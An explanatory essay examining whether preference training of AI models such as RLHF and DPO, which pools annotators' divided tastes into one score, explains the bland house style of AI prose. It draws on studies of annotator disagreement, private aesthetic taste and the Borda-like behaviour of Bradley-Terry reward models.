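# Does aggregating divided tastes make AI assistants write blandly?

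## The complaint about AI prose and the argument that preference training causes it

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. In one stage of their training, paid annotators or ordinary users compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and the model is trained to make answers of the preferred kind more likely. Many readers recognize the resulting prose within a few lines, and a good number of them dislike it. One explanation is that the style comes from these comparisons. People disagree about good writing, but the training turns their divided choices into a single score. On this account, the prose that scores best is inoffensive to most readers but loved by few.

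### What readers object to

Some complaints concern a turn of phrase. Dolan (2026), in *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history*, gives the example "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Classical rhetoric calls this figure epanorthosis, and the preprint that Dolan reports on found early signs that models overuse it in some genres and underuse it in others. The habit has lasted longer than the more notorious overuse of em dashes. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), written for the marketing firm Graphite, found that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, uses em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT, but says what things aren't 12 times as often as human writers do.

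Other complaints concern the content of stories. In a New York Times piece excerpted in *Sam Kriss on AI Writing* (2025), the essayist Sam Kriss observed that models asked for science fiction often name the protagonist Elara Voss. Hundreds of self-published books on Amazon now feature an Elara or Elena Voss, and none did before 2023.

For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) hired 18 professional writers to edit 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction by models of that year, and sorted the faults they found into seven categories, including clichés and unnecessary exposition. One prompt asked for an account of dining with one's father at a restaurant called Miyako's. In the model's paragraph, "the hum of conversation mingles with the clinking of chopsticks", and the chef nods, "his eyes twinkling beneath a stern brow". The edited version gives the visits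 a reason by adding that the narrator and her father have been coming for two years, since her mother died.

The complaints do not all point the same way. Fowler (2026), in *LLM Voice*, a short note by a well-known software author, describes a desire to read on that "atrophies, sometimes to the point of revulsion", and admits that he can't necessarily say why. Users of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 called its writing "unwieldy" and "hard to read", and the company's chief executive conceded the point, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. When Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked 19 people with expertise in fields from journalism to philosophy to define "slop", the popular word for poor AI text, nine mentioned irrelevance, seven repetition and seven factual errors, so the word covers a good deal besides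 style. (Copy-editors then barely agreed on which whole texts deserved it.)

There is also an opposite complaint, that AI fiction tries too hard. Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* relays a critic's term for this, the "eyeball kick", a flashy move meant to wow the reader at once. One of the sample lines includes the phrase "emotions dyed and draped over sentences". Such writing is not cautious, and any theory of why AI prose is bland has to account for it.

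### How an assistant learns from people's choices

Training starts with a base model, a network that has learned from an enormous collection of text to continue whatever text it is given. A base model that receives the Miyako's prompt may write the scene or list further exercises from a creative-writing course, since real documents contain both. To turn the base model into an assistant, developers first use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers to requests.

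Preference comparisons usually come next. The reason for using them, as the researcher Nathan Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, his textbook on the method, is that people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. Chakrabarty and colleagues illustrate such a comparison with the paragraph about the chopsticks and a second, plainer one. In the plainer paragraph the narrator parks the car and walks a block; "At noon on a weekday, the restaurant is not busy"; the chef greets every customer at the bar in Japanese. An annotator reads both and marks one as better. (In practice developers prefer to draw both answers from the model in training or a close relative of it.)

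The mark carries little information. An annotator may favour the chopsticks paragraph for its atmosphere or for some other reason, and the mark will be the same. Some forms ask how much better the chosen answer is, on a scale of five or eight points, but Lambert notes that early work with the eight-point scale still reduced the grade to a binary signal before using it. The chosen answer may also be bad, because in the design that Chakrabarty and colleagues describe, the annotator cannot reject both answers, even if both are full of clichés.

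Suppose that ten annotators judge the pair and six choose the chopsticks. A developer can keep all ten votes, or can record a majority label, the single verdict "chopsticks better", and drop the four votes on the other side. Either way the next step is to turn verdicts into numbers, and the usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer one score, and the difference between two scores predicts how often people will choose one answer over the other:

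probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The formula predicts an even split when the two scores are equal, and the six-to-four split in the example when they differ by about 0.4. It uses only the answers' scores and no information about the reader.

Nobody can collect votes on every answer an assistant might give, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to assign scores of this kind to new answers. During reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a constraint, this process tends to push the assistant toward odd text that exploits flaws in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty from the score, which grows as the assistant's output probabilities move away from those of its starting version. A weight, β, sets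 the strength of the penalty, and a smaller β lets the assistant move further from its starting version to get a higher score. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the chosen paragraph relative to the rejected one. As in RLHF, β controls how far the assistant moves from its starting version. DPO takes less work than RLHF, but it still uses the Bradley-Terry formula and is no better at accounting for the four readers in ten who preferred the plain paragraph.

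Two current practices complicate this argument. Many developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), using tasks such as mathematics problems where a program can check the answer without relying on a reader's taste. Many teams also use AI models to do some or all of the comparing of responses. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI judgments behind the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected them. Tests of theories about those data therefore have to rely on partial evidence.

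### Who has made the argument

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, made an early version of this argument. In his note *Generative AI mode collapse*, which uses the Claude 2 and 3 models as points of comparison, he blames RLHF and related methods for a severe loss of diversity. Outputs "start to sound the same", like "ChatGPTese", and it is hard to get some models to write poetry that doesn't rhyme. He argues that developers accept this because the default answer looks better to a casual user and the lost variety shows only across a large body of text. He also rejects the idea that better judges would fix the problem, because editors and talent scouts also have different tastes, and training on their judgments would still merge them.

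Lambert gives a shorter version of the argument in Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*, where he lists five obstacles to good AI prose. The second is "Aggregate preferences suppress quirks." He explains that companies optimize many measures for "the average user", while many users "likely disagree on what good writing is". He doesn't develop the point further. The other obstacles include the low priority of style and the neutrality that companies ask of their models.

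The most explicit statement of this argument is Pangram's *The Information Theory Behind Why AI Writing Sucks* (2026), a guest post by Joe Stech, who edits a yearly science-fiction anthology. Pangram sells AI-text detection, so it has a commercial interest in the post's conclusion that AI voices will stay detectable for a long time. Stech imagines that his own writing scores 5 out of 5 from one rater and 2 from another, while a "sterile, symmetrical, heavily hedged" answer scores 4 from everyone. He argues that training favours the safe answer, and that many such judgments produce what he calls the Annotator Consensus Dialect. He predicts that assistants' output would prove closer to corporate communications than to literary fiction, but says he has not tested this.

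In Stech's example, the divisive text averages 3.5 and the safe one 4, so the safe one wins. Stech attributes this to variance, but a text that scored 5 and 4 would also vary, and its average of 4.5 would beat the safe text. The divisive text loses because one rater scores it two points below the safe one, while the other scores it only one point above. The example also uses ratings, whereas common practice, according to Lambert, is to train on rankings. If the raters compared the two texts directly, the first would pick the divisive one and the second the safe one, so the vote would be tied.

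### The five premises

Spelled out in full, the argument needs five claims:

1. Readers' disagreement about style is taste, and not error.
2. Training reduces that disagreement to one score per answer.
3. Training concentrates the model's output on the top-scored style.
4. The top score goes to a compromise style, one that few readers rank first and few dislike.
5. That compromise style is the style people complain about.

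Premise 1 matters because pooling judgments is the right way to handle mistakes. If the four annotators who chose the plain restaurant paragraph had misread it, outvoting them would improve the data. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that current RLHF wrongly treats disagreement as noise, and that majority voting or averaging then suppresses minority views. The harm also accumulates, because a user whose tastes are in the minority on formality, detail and communication style gets a model that matches none of them.

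The single score in premise 2 is built into the Bradley-Terry formula, though developers can choose other formulas. Premise 3 is a separate claim that is easy to assume without noticing. A model could score the chopsticks paragraph slightly higher and still write in the plain manner four times out of ten, as the annotators' votes would suggest. If the difference in score is small, something else in training must make the model write in the higher-scoring style almost every time.

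The argument depends mostly on premise 4, and the restaurant pair shows why that premise is not obvious. Suppose the six annotators who chose the chopsticks belong to a taste group, meaning readers who share a stable favourite style, and that this group makes up more than half of all readers. The top score may then go to the majority's favourite style, however ornate it is. A compromise can win only if one is available, perhaps a third paragraph with a single touch of atmosphere and otherwise plain sentences, which both camps find acceptable. The scoring must also rank a paragraph that everyone finds acceptable above one that six in ten like best. Someone can therefore accept premises 1 to 3 and still expect an assistant to have a loud, consistent and divisive voice.

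Premise 5 connects the theory to the house style of actual AI prose, meaning its recurring wording, rhythm and story material. The eyeball kicks fit this premise poorly, since a line about draped emotions is hard to picture as everyone's second choice. A house style could also come from tastes the raters share, with their disagreements playing no part. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), for example, proposes that human evaluators, drawn disproportionately from technical and educated populations, tend to reward clearly structured prose, and that RLHF amplifies the headings, lists and em dashes that go with it.

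### Three things that "bland" can mean

Part of the argument's appeal comes from the word "bland", which critics apply to three different properties.

In this argument, "bland" describes a compromise style, which is defined by how readers rank it against the alternatives, so nobody can identify it from the text alone. A flat, hedged paragraph, for example, might be the favourite of a large group of readers who want information quickly.

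Phrasing becomes familiar when readers meet it often. Kriss cites the verb "delves", which appeared in roughly one in 10,000 abstracts in the biomedical database PubMed in 2022, and whose use had risen by 2,700% by 2024. Such words need not have started out as a compromise between different tastes. In an experiment in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), participants chose between variants of the same text. They slightly favoured the words that preference training had probably promoted, picking the variant with more of them 52.4% of the time. Among the items that contained "nuanced", the figure fell to 46.6%, which the paper suggests may be because that word had begun to stand out. Readers can apparently prefer a word at first and then tire of it once that preference has made it common.

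Sameness is a property of a whole collection of answers. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) calls it homogenization and defines it as an output distribution becoming less diverse; diversity loss is the plainer term. It occurs whenever output concentrates on one style, whatever the style. The name Elara Voss is perfectly good until it appears in story after story. Readers would also tire of an assistant that wrote every restaurant scene like the plain Miyako's paragraph, with the car parked and the block walked, even if no single scene was a cliché or a compromise.

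The difference helps explain an apparent contradiction in the complaints. Hindustan Times' *AI often makes writing worse. (Even if it makes it better)* calls AI prose "bland, plasticky, human-ish", but also reports a blind test at the University of Villanova in which readers rated an AI story "higher quality and more absorbing" than a human one. Two stories are weak evidence for any general claim about quality. Still, readers can, without contradiction, prefer an AI text in a single blind comparison and be sick of the style by the fiftieth example. A preference comparison records only the first reaction.

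## How much readers disagree about good prose

Suppose again that ten annotators compare the two restaurant paragraphs and six choose the one with the chopsticks. Perhaps six love atmosphere and four hate it, and all ten would vote the same way next week. Or perhaps all ten are close to indifferent, and each would pick the chopsticks six times out of ten, depending on mood and attention. The tally is the same in both cases, but a second round of voting would show the difference. Annotators with firm tastes would repeat their choice every time, while those choosing at random with those odds would repeat it only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 plus 0.4 × 0.4).

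Premise 1, that readers' disagreement about style is taste and not error, requires each reader to choose consistently, both when repeating a comparison and across different texts. An annotator might always prefer the plain version of a restaurant scene because her father took her to a restaurant like it. She belongs in a group of readers who prefer plain prose only if she also picks the plain version of other scenes, such as one at a funeral or on a train.

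### Split votes in two preference datasets

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with two datasets whose makers had published only pooled labels. With the makers' help, they released the individual votes. Most of the prompts are open-ended requests from real users.

In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. They picked a winner or declared a tie, and said whether the winner was significantly or only slightly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each answer separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues inferred a preference from the gap between the two scores. They called a pair "diverging" if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2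 pairs diverge. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator found the first answer significantly better and at least one found the second significantly better.

Such percentages depend on how many people vote, since an extra voter can only add disagreement. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's κ (kappa), which compares the annotators' disagreement with the amount that chance alone would produce:

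κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

"Chance" here means annotators who use each label as often as the real ones do, but without looking at the answers. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. The paper's version squares the distance between labels, so two annotators who each find a different answer significantly better add far more to the measured disagreement than one who says "tie" and one who says "slightly better". MultiPref has a κ of 0.268 and HelpSteer2 has 0.389, so by this measure their annotators disagreed 73% and 61% as much as they would have by chance.

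Low agreement could reflect differing tastes or random choices. To find the causes, Zhang and colleagues read pairs on which readers disagreed. They drew up ten categories of cause from 100 pairs per dataset. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset, agreeing moderately well (κ of 0.59 and 0.58). A disagreement could have several causes, so the shares below overlap.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
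|---|---|---|
| Length (verbosity) | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The remaining categories mostly concern refusals. In a typical dispute over length, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer had 356 words and the other 53. Disputes over aesthetic taste arise with creative requests. One user asked for a refried bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, and had to choose between a response with a "mumbling pot" and one with a "kitchen-bramble".

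The hand-coded sample is small. If the percentages rest on the 100 pairs, aesthetic taste in MultiPref comes to 14 pairs, and sampling error alone could put the true share anywhere from about 9% to 22%. Disputes over aesthetic taste affect about 5% of all pairs in each dataset (14% of 39% in MultiPref, 22% of 24% in HelpSteer2), while disputes over length affect roughly 15% in MultiPref and 11% in HelpSteer2. The low share for aesthetic taste partly reflects what users request, since few people ask an assistant for poems. Some complaints about AI prose, such as the repeated use of the name Elara Voss, aren't about length, but annotators' divisions over length and layout are much better documented than their divisions over voice.

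Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than mistakes. Their evidence is indirect, because a coder who sees why a sensible person might prefer either necklace answer still can't tell whether the annotator who picked the short one had a lasting preference or was just tired after a long shift. In their tests, standard reward models still favoured one answer almost as decisively when annotators were split as when they agreed.

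### Votes without a preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people, asked the same political question months apart, gave answers that were hardly related. These people had no opinion but answered anyway, and Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes. Other people form a preference on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. This constructed preference partly reflects what they care about, but a change of wording or order can reverse it.

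They looked for such answers in PRISM, a preference dataset in which people scored chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale, by finding cases where one person had scored nearly the same exchange more than once. Of the 683 pairs of scores they found, 136, or 20%, differed by at least 15 points. One annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave scores of 89 and then 15 to a correct explanation of whether one can bury a geocache.

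Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 44 involved exactly the same exchange. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts of the task, such as a failure to read the reply, and one as a real but unsettled attitude. The 57% is a share of repeats already selected for inconsistency, so it does not mean that most annotations are non-attitudes. In the full set, four out of five pairs of scores fell within 15 points of each other. The median annotator, however, was inconsistent on 56% of their own repeats, so people with many repeats were presumably steadier than people with few. The non-attitude label also depends on the content. An erratic score for a greeting counts as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to have an attitude about.

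None of this concerns prose style, and scoring is a different task from choosing. Someone's scores on a 100-point scale can drift even if they pick the same restaurant paragraph every time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes more direct than answering the survey questions Converse studied, and that clear differences in quality probably elicit stable preferences. Preferences based on small differences in style may be less stable. The nearly even split in the word-choice experiment described earlier could have come from mild but opposed tastes or from people who barely cared.

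Noise did not cancel out in a second dataset, PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful requests were. The less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. If careless annotators judging style similarly favored responses that were longer or had more headings, their votes would push a model toward those features without expressing anyone's taste. Harm ratings can't establish whether careless annotators have this bias.

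Annotators may also disagree because they interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Repeating the question would not reveal this, because each would answer consistently. HelpSteer2 asked annotators to rate helpfulness, and one who equates that with thoroughness might reward the 356-word answer about necklaces every time while privately preferring the short one.

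Some labelling data show stable differences between people. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) presents a statistical method that separates three sources of disagreement: the difficulty of the item, each annotator's habits, and the tendency of particular annotators to agree with each other. In its case study, which was not about style, the disagreement came mainly from stable habits and from recurring agreement between particular annotators, which random voting would not produce. Items that everyone found ambiguous contributed less.

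### Private and shared taste

Psychologists who study beauty can separate taste from noise by asking each person to rate the same things twice. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) asked 95 women, mostly psychology students in Vienna, to rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces on a seven-point scale, then to rate them again a week later.

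The two sessions allow the researchers to divide the variation in ratings into parts. Some pictures please nearly everyone more than others do, and this part is shared taste. Some please a particular woman more than the general ranking and her own average would predict, and do so again a week later; this part is private taste. Whatever changes unpredictably between the sessions is error. The measure that Leder and colleagues use, which the psychologist Johannes Hönekopp introduced for faces, leaves the error out:

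private share = private variation ÷ (private variation + shared variation)

Among the women told to follow their own taste, the private share was 0.74 for the paintings and 0.36 for the faces. Error made up 23% of all variation in the painting ratings, compared with 47% for private taste and 16% for shared taste. Most of the rest came from some women giving higher ratings overall. Consistent with this, a woman's two sets of painting ratings correlated at 0.71 on average, while two different women's ratings correlated at only about 0.2.

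Studies of voices give similar results. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, the private share ranged from 0.59 for speech directed at infants to 0.75 for speech directed at adults, and was 0.74 for pop singing. People were less consistent here. Their first and second ratings had an average correlation of 0.49, and a few people showed almost no consistency. The review *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment* reports that individual differences commonly explain at least half the variance in aesthetic judgments.

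The method does not find private taste everywhere, which is a reason to trust it. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* applied it to judgements of strangers' photographs. For gender, two sets of ratings by the same person correlated at 0.87 and ratings by different people at 0.79, so almost all of the stable variation was shared. For dominance, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37, so personal standards could explain much more of the stable variation.

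Leder and colleagues told half of their participants to ignore their own taste and rate each picture as other people would. For faces, the average ratings of the two groups correlated almost perfectly (0.98). For paintings, the correlation was 0.64, and the instruction lowered the private share only from 0.74 to 0.68. If prose resembles abstract painting, asking annotators to judge on behalf of the average user won't remove their own tastes from their ratings, because they have only a vague idea of what the average user likes.

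Private taste also has more influence on judgments when the items are alike. Hönekopp warned that a uniform set of pictures can inflate the share attributed to private taste, and Leder and colleagues chose a varied set for that reason. Developers tend to compare similar items when they draw both answers in a comparison from the same model. The two answers will often be about equally competent, so the choice between them depends more on taste or chance.

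An average can also be very reliable even when individuals disagree. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, a study of photographs, the researchers repeatedly split the participants into random halves and compared the halves' average beauty ratings. The averages correlated at 0.976, although one person's ratings correlated with another's at only about 0.40. A company that repeated its annotation with new people might get nearly the same scores and mistake that stability for consensus.

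### Poems and short stories

These repeat studies show consistency over time, the first half of the test, but only for pictures, faces and voices. The studies of literature are more relevant here but have weaker designs.

*Individual Ratings of Vividness Predict Aesthetic Appeal in Poetry* (Belfi, Vessel and Starr, 2017) reports a study in which online participants rated haiku and sonnets for appeal, vividness and emotional tone. The study had more than 400 participants, according to the Max Planck Society's *Pictures in your head*. They disagreed strongly about which poems were appealing but generally agreed about whether a poem's emotion was positive or negative. Their agreement about tone is evidence against misreading or inattention as the explanation, since careless readers should have disagreed about tone too. Their tastes still had something in common, since vivid imagery was the strongest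 predictor of appeal across participants.

*Different routes to liking* (Mak, Faber and Willems, 2022) combined three experiments in which 270 Dutch speakers read literary short stories. Each reader said how good a story was and rated it on adjectives such as "sad", "witty" and "suspenseful". Everyone tended to like stories that they found interesting or beautiful. Sadness had no clear effect on average, but some readers liked a story more the sadder they found it, and others liked it less. Suspense and humour pleased most readers but put some off.

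A writer who went by the average reader would conclude that the amount of sadness hardly matters. According to the argument about bland AI prose, training does something similar with style. But each participant read only two to four stories, once each, so the estimate for any one person is rough. The estimate of how much readers vary across the whole group is more reliable.

### Lay readers and experts

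A taste group's preferences must also stay the same from one text to the next. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) looked for consistent preferences in five existing datasets, which covered 101 readers and 1,471 stories and synopses written by people and AI models. They measured 17 features of each text, including sentence length, variety of vocabulary, range of themes, swings of mood, and how predictable the wording was to a language model.

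They then built a separate statistical model of each reader. It received the differences in features between two texts and learned to guess which one that reader had scored higher. Marco and colleagues recorded how heavily each model relied on each feature, and had an algorithm sort the readers into two groups on that basis, without telling it who they were. (They settled on two after standard checks, though an algorithm of this kind will divide a smooth continuum in two as readily as a population with two real camps.)

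One group consisted mostly of lay readers, business students and online crowdworkers. Sentence length, depth of subordinate clauses, variety of vocabulary and ease of reading best predicted their choices. The AI synopses that the business students often preferred had longer, more intricate sentences than the human ones but scored as easier to read. Range of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and mood counted for more in the other group, which was mostly critics and professional writers. The stories these readers favoured were less cheerful, varied more in emotion, and had looser connections between neighbouring sentences. Creative writing students fell into both groups.

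The individual models could make predictions for pairs outside their training data, so this study partly meets the second half of the test, consistency across texts. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a new pair may contain stories from pairs in the model's training data. Marco and colleagues also did not have any reader's second opinion of the same story.

The contrast between lay readers and experts has a more serious problem, which the following four of the five datasets illustrate.

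| Readers | Texts | Human writers | AI writers | AI text preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Film synopses, about 80 words | Ordinary writers | A small fine-tuned model | 58% |
| 10 creative-writing students | A comic duel with a pterodactyl, 250–1,200 words | Writing students | 12 models of 2023 | 23% |
| 6 literary experts | Film synopses, about 600 words | The novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13% |
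| 7 critics and writers | Short stories | *New Yorker* authors | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1.3 | 2% |

The studies in the table differ in their texts as well as their readers, so the last column can't show how much expertise reduces the appeal of AI writing. The experts compared AI texts with writing by Patricio Pron and from *The New Yorker*, while the business students compared them with lightly edited synopses from Wikipedia and a film database. The texts also differed in length. An 80-word synopsis has little room for swings of mood, so a model of someone who read only synopses could hardly learn that he values such swings. Giving critics and business students the same stories would separate the effect of the reader from the effect of the text. Such a test would also need newer AI writers, since developers have long since replaced all the ones used in these studies.

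Mak and colleagues found no sign that experience explained their readers' differences. Neither reading habits nor a test of how many authors a person could recognize predicted who liked sad or suspenseful stories. Most participants were students, however, so there could still be a difference between amateurs and professional critics.

If critics and lay readers have different tastes, some complaints about AI prose may have nothing to do with compromise. Suppose a company's annotators mostly resemble the business students. They might agree with one another fairly well, and training would then produce the elaborate but easy sentences they like. The chopsticks paragraph could win by a wide margin. Critics would hate the result as a matter of taste, as premise 1 requires, but the data would not include their opinions, so no better way of combining the annotators' votes could recover them.

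## How split judgments become one score and one dominant answer

A developer turns annotators' votes on each pair of answers into a label, fits scores to the labels, and then trains the assistant to write answers that score well. Premise 2, that training reduces disagreement to one score per answer, concerns the first two steps. Premise 3, that training concentrates output on the top-scored style, concerns the third step, where a minority taste can lose the most influence.

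### From votes to a label

The majority label is the same whether three of five annotators choose the chopsticks paragraph or all five do, so it doesn't show whether they disagreed.

Collecting many similar pairs recovers some of the lost information. Suppose 60% of all readers prefer atmospheric restaurant scenes to plain ones, and a developer collects thousands of such pairs, each judged by the majority of five new annotators. By chance, some panels will have a majority who prefer the plain scene. The atmospheric scene will win about 68% of the labels, so the minority taste will still appear in the data, but at 32% instead of 40%. The minority's share shrinks proportionally more when readers are less evenly divided. If 80% prefer atmosphere, it wins 94% of the labels. With one annotator per pair, as in some public datasets, the labels would match the readers' shares.

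Some developers discard pairs of responses that split annotators. According to Zhang and colleagues, the original public version of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement. A reward model trained on the rest learns mainly from comparisons on which people agree, so no annotator's vote determines how it scores matters of taste.

Forced choice also hides how strongly annotators prefer an answer. An annotator who loves the chopsticks and one who would happily accept either paragraph give the same vote. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead let people accept as many answers as they liked. They had an AI model write questions on contentious Malaysian subjects, such as religion, language and working life, based on topics that recurred in Malaysian online discussions. They used three AI models to generate three answers to each question. Three participants from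 a pool of 20 Malaysians then marked each answer as acceptable or not and gave a reason.

This produced 321 judgments, each covering three answers. Participants accepted exactly one answer in 28.0% of judgments, two in 43.6%, all three in 26.5% and none in 1.9%. Requiring them to pick a single winner would have left at least one other acceptable answer unrecorded in 70% of judgments.

Chua and colleagues also report that on 79% of the 107 questions, two or more answers each won approval from at least two of three participants. They use "hidden consensus" for the answers that a single-winner rule would discard, which is a stronger term than the counts support. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each of them had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would still have had two or more answers with majority approval. The written reasons suggest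 that participants were not choosing at random, but a general willingness to accept answers is enough to explain the 79%.

The study had few participants, who were told that disagreement was expected and that they could accept any number of answers. It also concerned values, and people may be more or less tolerant when judging prose. The form of the question still matters for style, because a style is a compromise partly when few readers dislike it, and a forced choice doesn't record what readers dislike.

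### From labels to a score

The Bradley-Terry model does not require majority labels. For a single pair of answers, A and B, let p be the share of votes for A, and let q be the share that the model predicts from the difference between their scores. Training adjusts the scores to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The loss is smallest when q equals p, which happens when the difference between the scores is log(p / (1 − p)). An even vote gives a difference of 0, a 60/40 vote gives 0.41 and an 80/20 vote gives 1.39. A developer who trains on every vote can therefore, in principle, recover the split from the scores.

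If the developer trains on the majority label instead, p becomes 1 for any pair with a winner. No finite score gap then minimizes the loss, because widening the gap always reduces the loss further. In practice the gap stops growing because training ends, or because the same network also has to fit other pairs with opposite labels.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much of the split real reward models preserve. They trained two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, as reward models, one on majority labels and the other on every individual vote. They then gave each version 500 new MultiPref pairs and recorded the probability it assigned to the answer it scored higher being preferred. A reward model that had learned which pairs divide people would assign probabilities near 50% for the most evenly split ones.

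| Type of pair | Pairs | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| No annotator opposed the majority's choice | 127 | 78.6% | 66.9% |
| Most annotators called a tie | 141 | 66.3% | 58.0% |
| Diverging preferences | 178 | 79.8% | 66.3% |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 74 | 82.0% | 69.0% |

Training on every vote made the reward model less confident about everything. But it remained almost as confident about divisive pairs as about agreed ones, and both versions were most confident about the pairs that divided people most sharply. For many divisive pairs, 66% is reasonable, since a vote of three to one would justify 75%. The clearer error is in the first row, because nobody dissented on those pairs and a model trained on every vote should have been close to certain. The result was slightly better on HelpSteer2, where training on every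 vote gave an average of 71.8% for agreed pairs and 67.8% for diverging ones.

So the disagreement mostly made the models less confident in general, and their scores held little information about which particular pairs were divisive. These were small models trained on about 10,000 pairs each, and more data might help. But part of the problem comes from using a single number. Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer, with a wider range if readers are likely to disagree about it. They measured how often each method ranked a sharply divisive pair as more divisive than one that annotators agreed on. Guessing would be right half the time. The ordinary Bradley-Terry models were right 44% to 49% of the time. The best of the new models reached 62% on MultiPref, where it predicted annotators' choices as accurately as the ordinary ones, and 65%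 on HelpSteer2. The text of an answer evidently contains some clues to how divisive it is, which a single score can't represent.

Replacing the annotators with an AI judge doesn't reveal where people disagree. When Zhang and colleagues used a standard prompt to have a language model compare two answers, the model picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators' preferences diverged and 73.1% of the pairs where they agreed. A developer who collected only those verdicts would have no record that people disagreed.

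### Why the choice of pairs matters

With only two answers, the difference between two scores can represent any split. With three answers it often can't. Suppose that annotators also see a third restaurant paragraph, a clumsier version of the plain one. Six readers in ten like the chopsticks best, then the plain paragraph, then the clumsy one. The other four dislike atmosphere so much that they rank the plain paragraph first, the clumsy one second and the chopsticks last. If each pair comes up equally often, the scores that fit the votes best give these predictions:

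| Comparison | Actual votes | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Plain preferred to chopsticks | 40% | 58% |
| Chopsticks preferred to clumsy | 60% | 78% |
| Plain preferred to clumsy | 100% | 82% |

The plain paragraph gets the highest score, although most readers prefer the chopsticks to either alternative. The scores reverse the majority's preference on the original pair even though the developer has kept every vote.

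*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains this with a general proof that Bradley-Terry scores rank answers in the same order as their Borda counts. The Borda count is named after an old voting rule, and here it means an answer's average win rate against the other answers. The plain paragraph wins 40% of its comparisons with the chopsticks and 100% with the clumsy paragraph, for an average of 70%. The chopsticks win 60% against each of the other two, so they average 60%.

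This happens because, when the scores fit the data best, each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins, even if the prediction for each opponent is wrong. In the table, the plain paragraph's predicted win rates are 58% and 82%, and its actual rates are 40% and 100%. Both pairs sum to 140%. Only a higher score can raise an answer's predicted wins, so an answer with more actual wins ends up with a higher score.

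The theorem assumes unlimited votes, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a separate, freely adjustable score for every answer. Real reward models are neural networks that learn from limited data, so they follow the Borda order only approximately. The assumption about random pairs matters most here. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that whenever people's preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry pattern exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which answers the developer sampled for comparison. In the restaurant example, if annotators see the chopsticks against the plain paragraph ten times as often as either of the other pairs, the chopsticks take the lead, with a predicted 58% of the votes against the plain paragraph, even though readers' preferences are unchanged.

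Developers usually draw the answers from the model in training or a closely related one, so the model's existing habits influence the scores. If the model often writes clumsy plain paragraphs, its good plain paragraphs win more comparisons easily, and the same is true of atmospheric paragraphs. The top-scored style therefore depends on the model's habits as well as readers' tastes. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of machine learning systems that combine people's preferences, point out that training objectives can implement a voting rule such as Borda even when their designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

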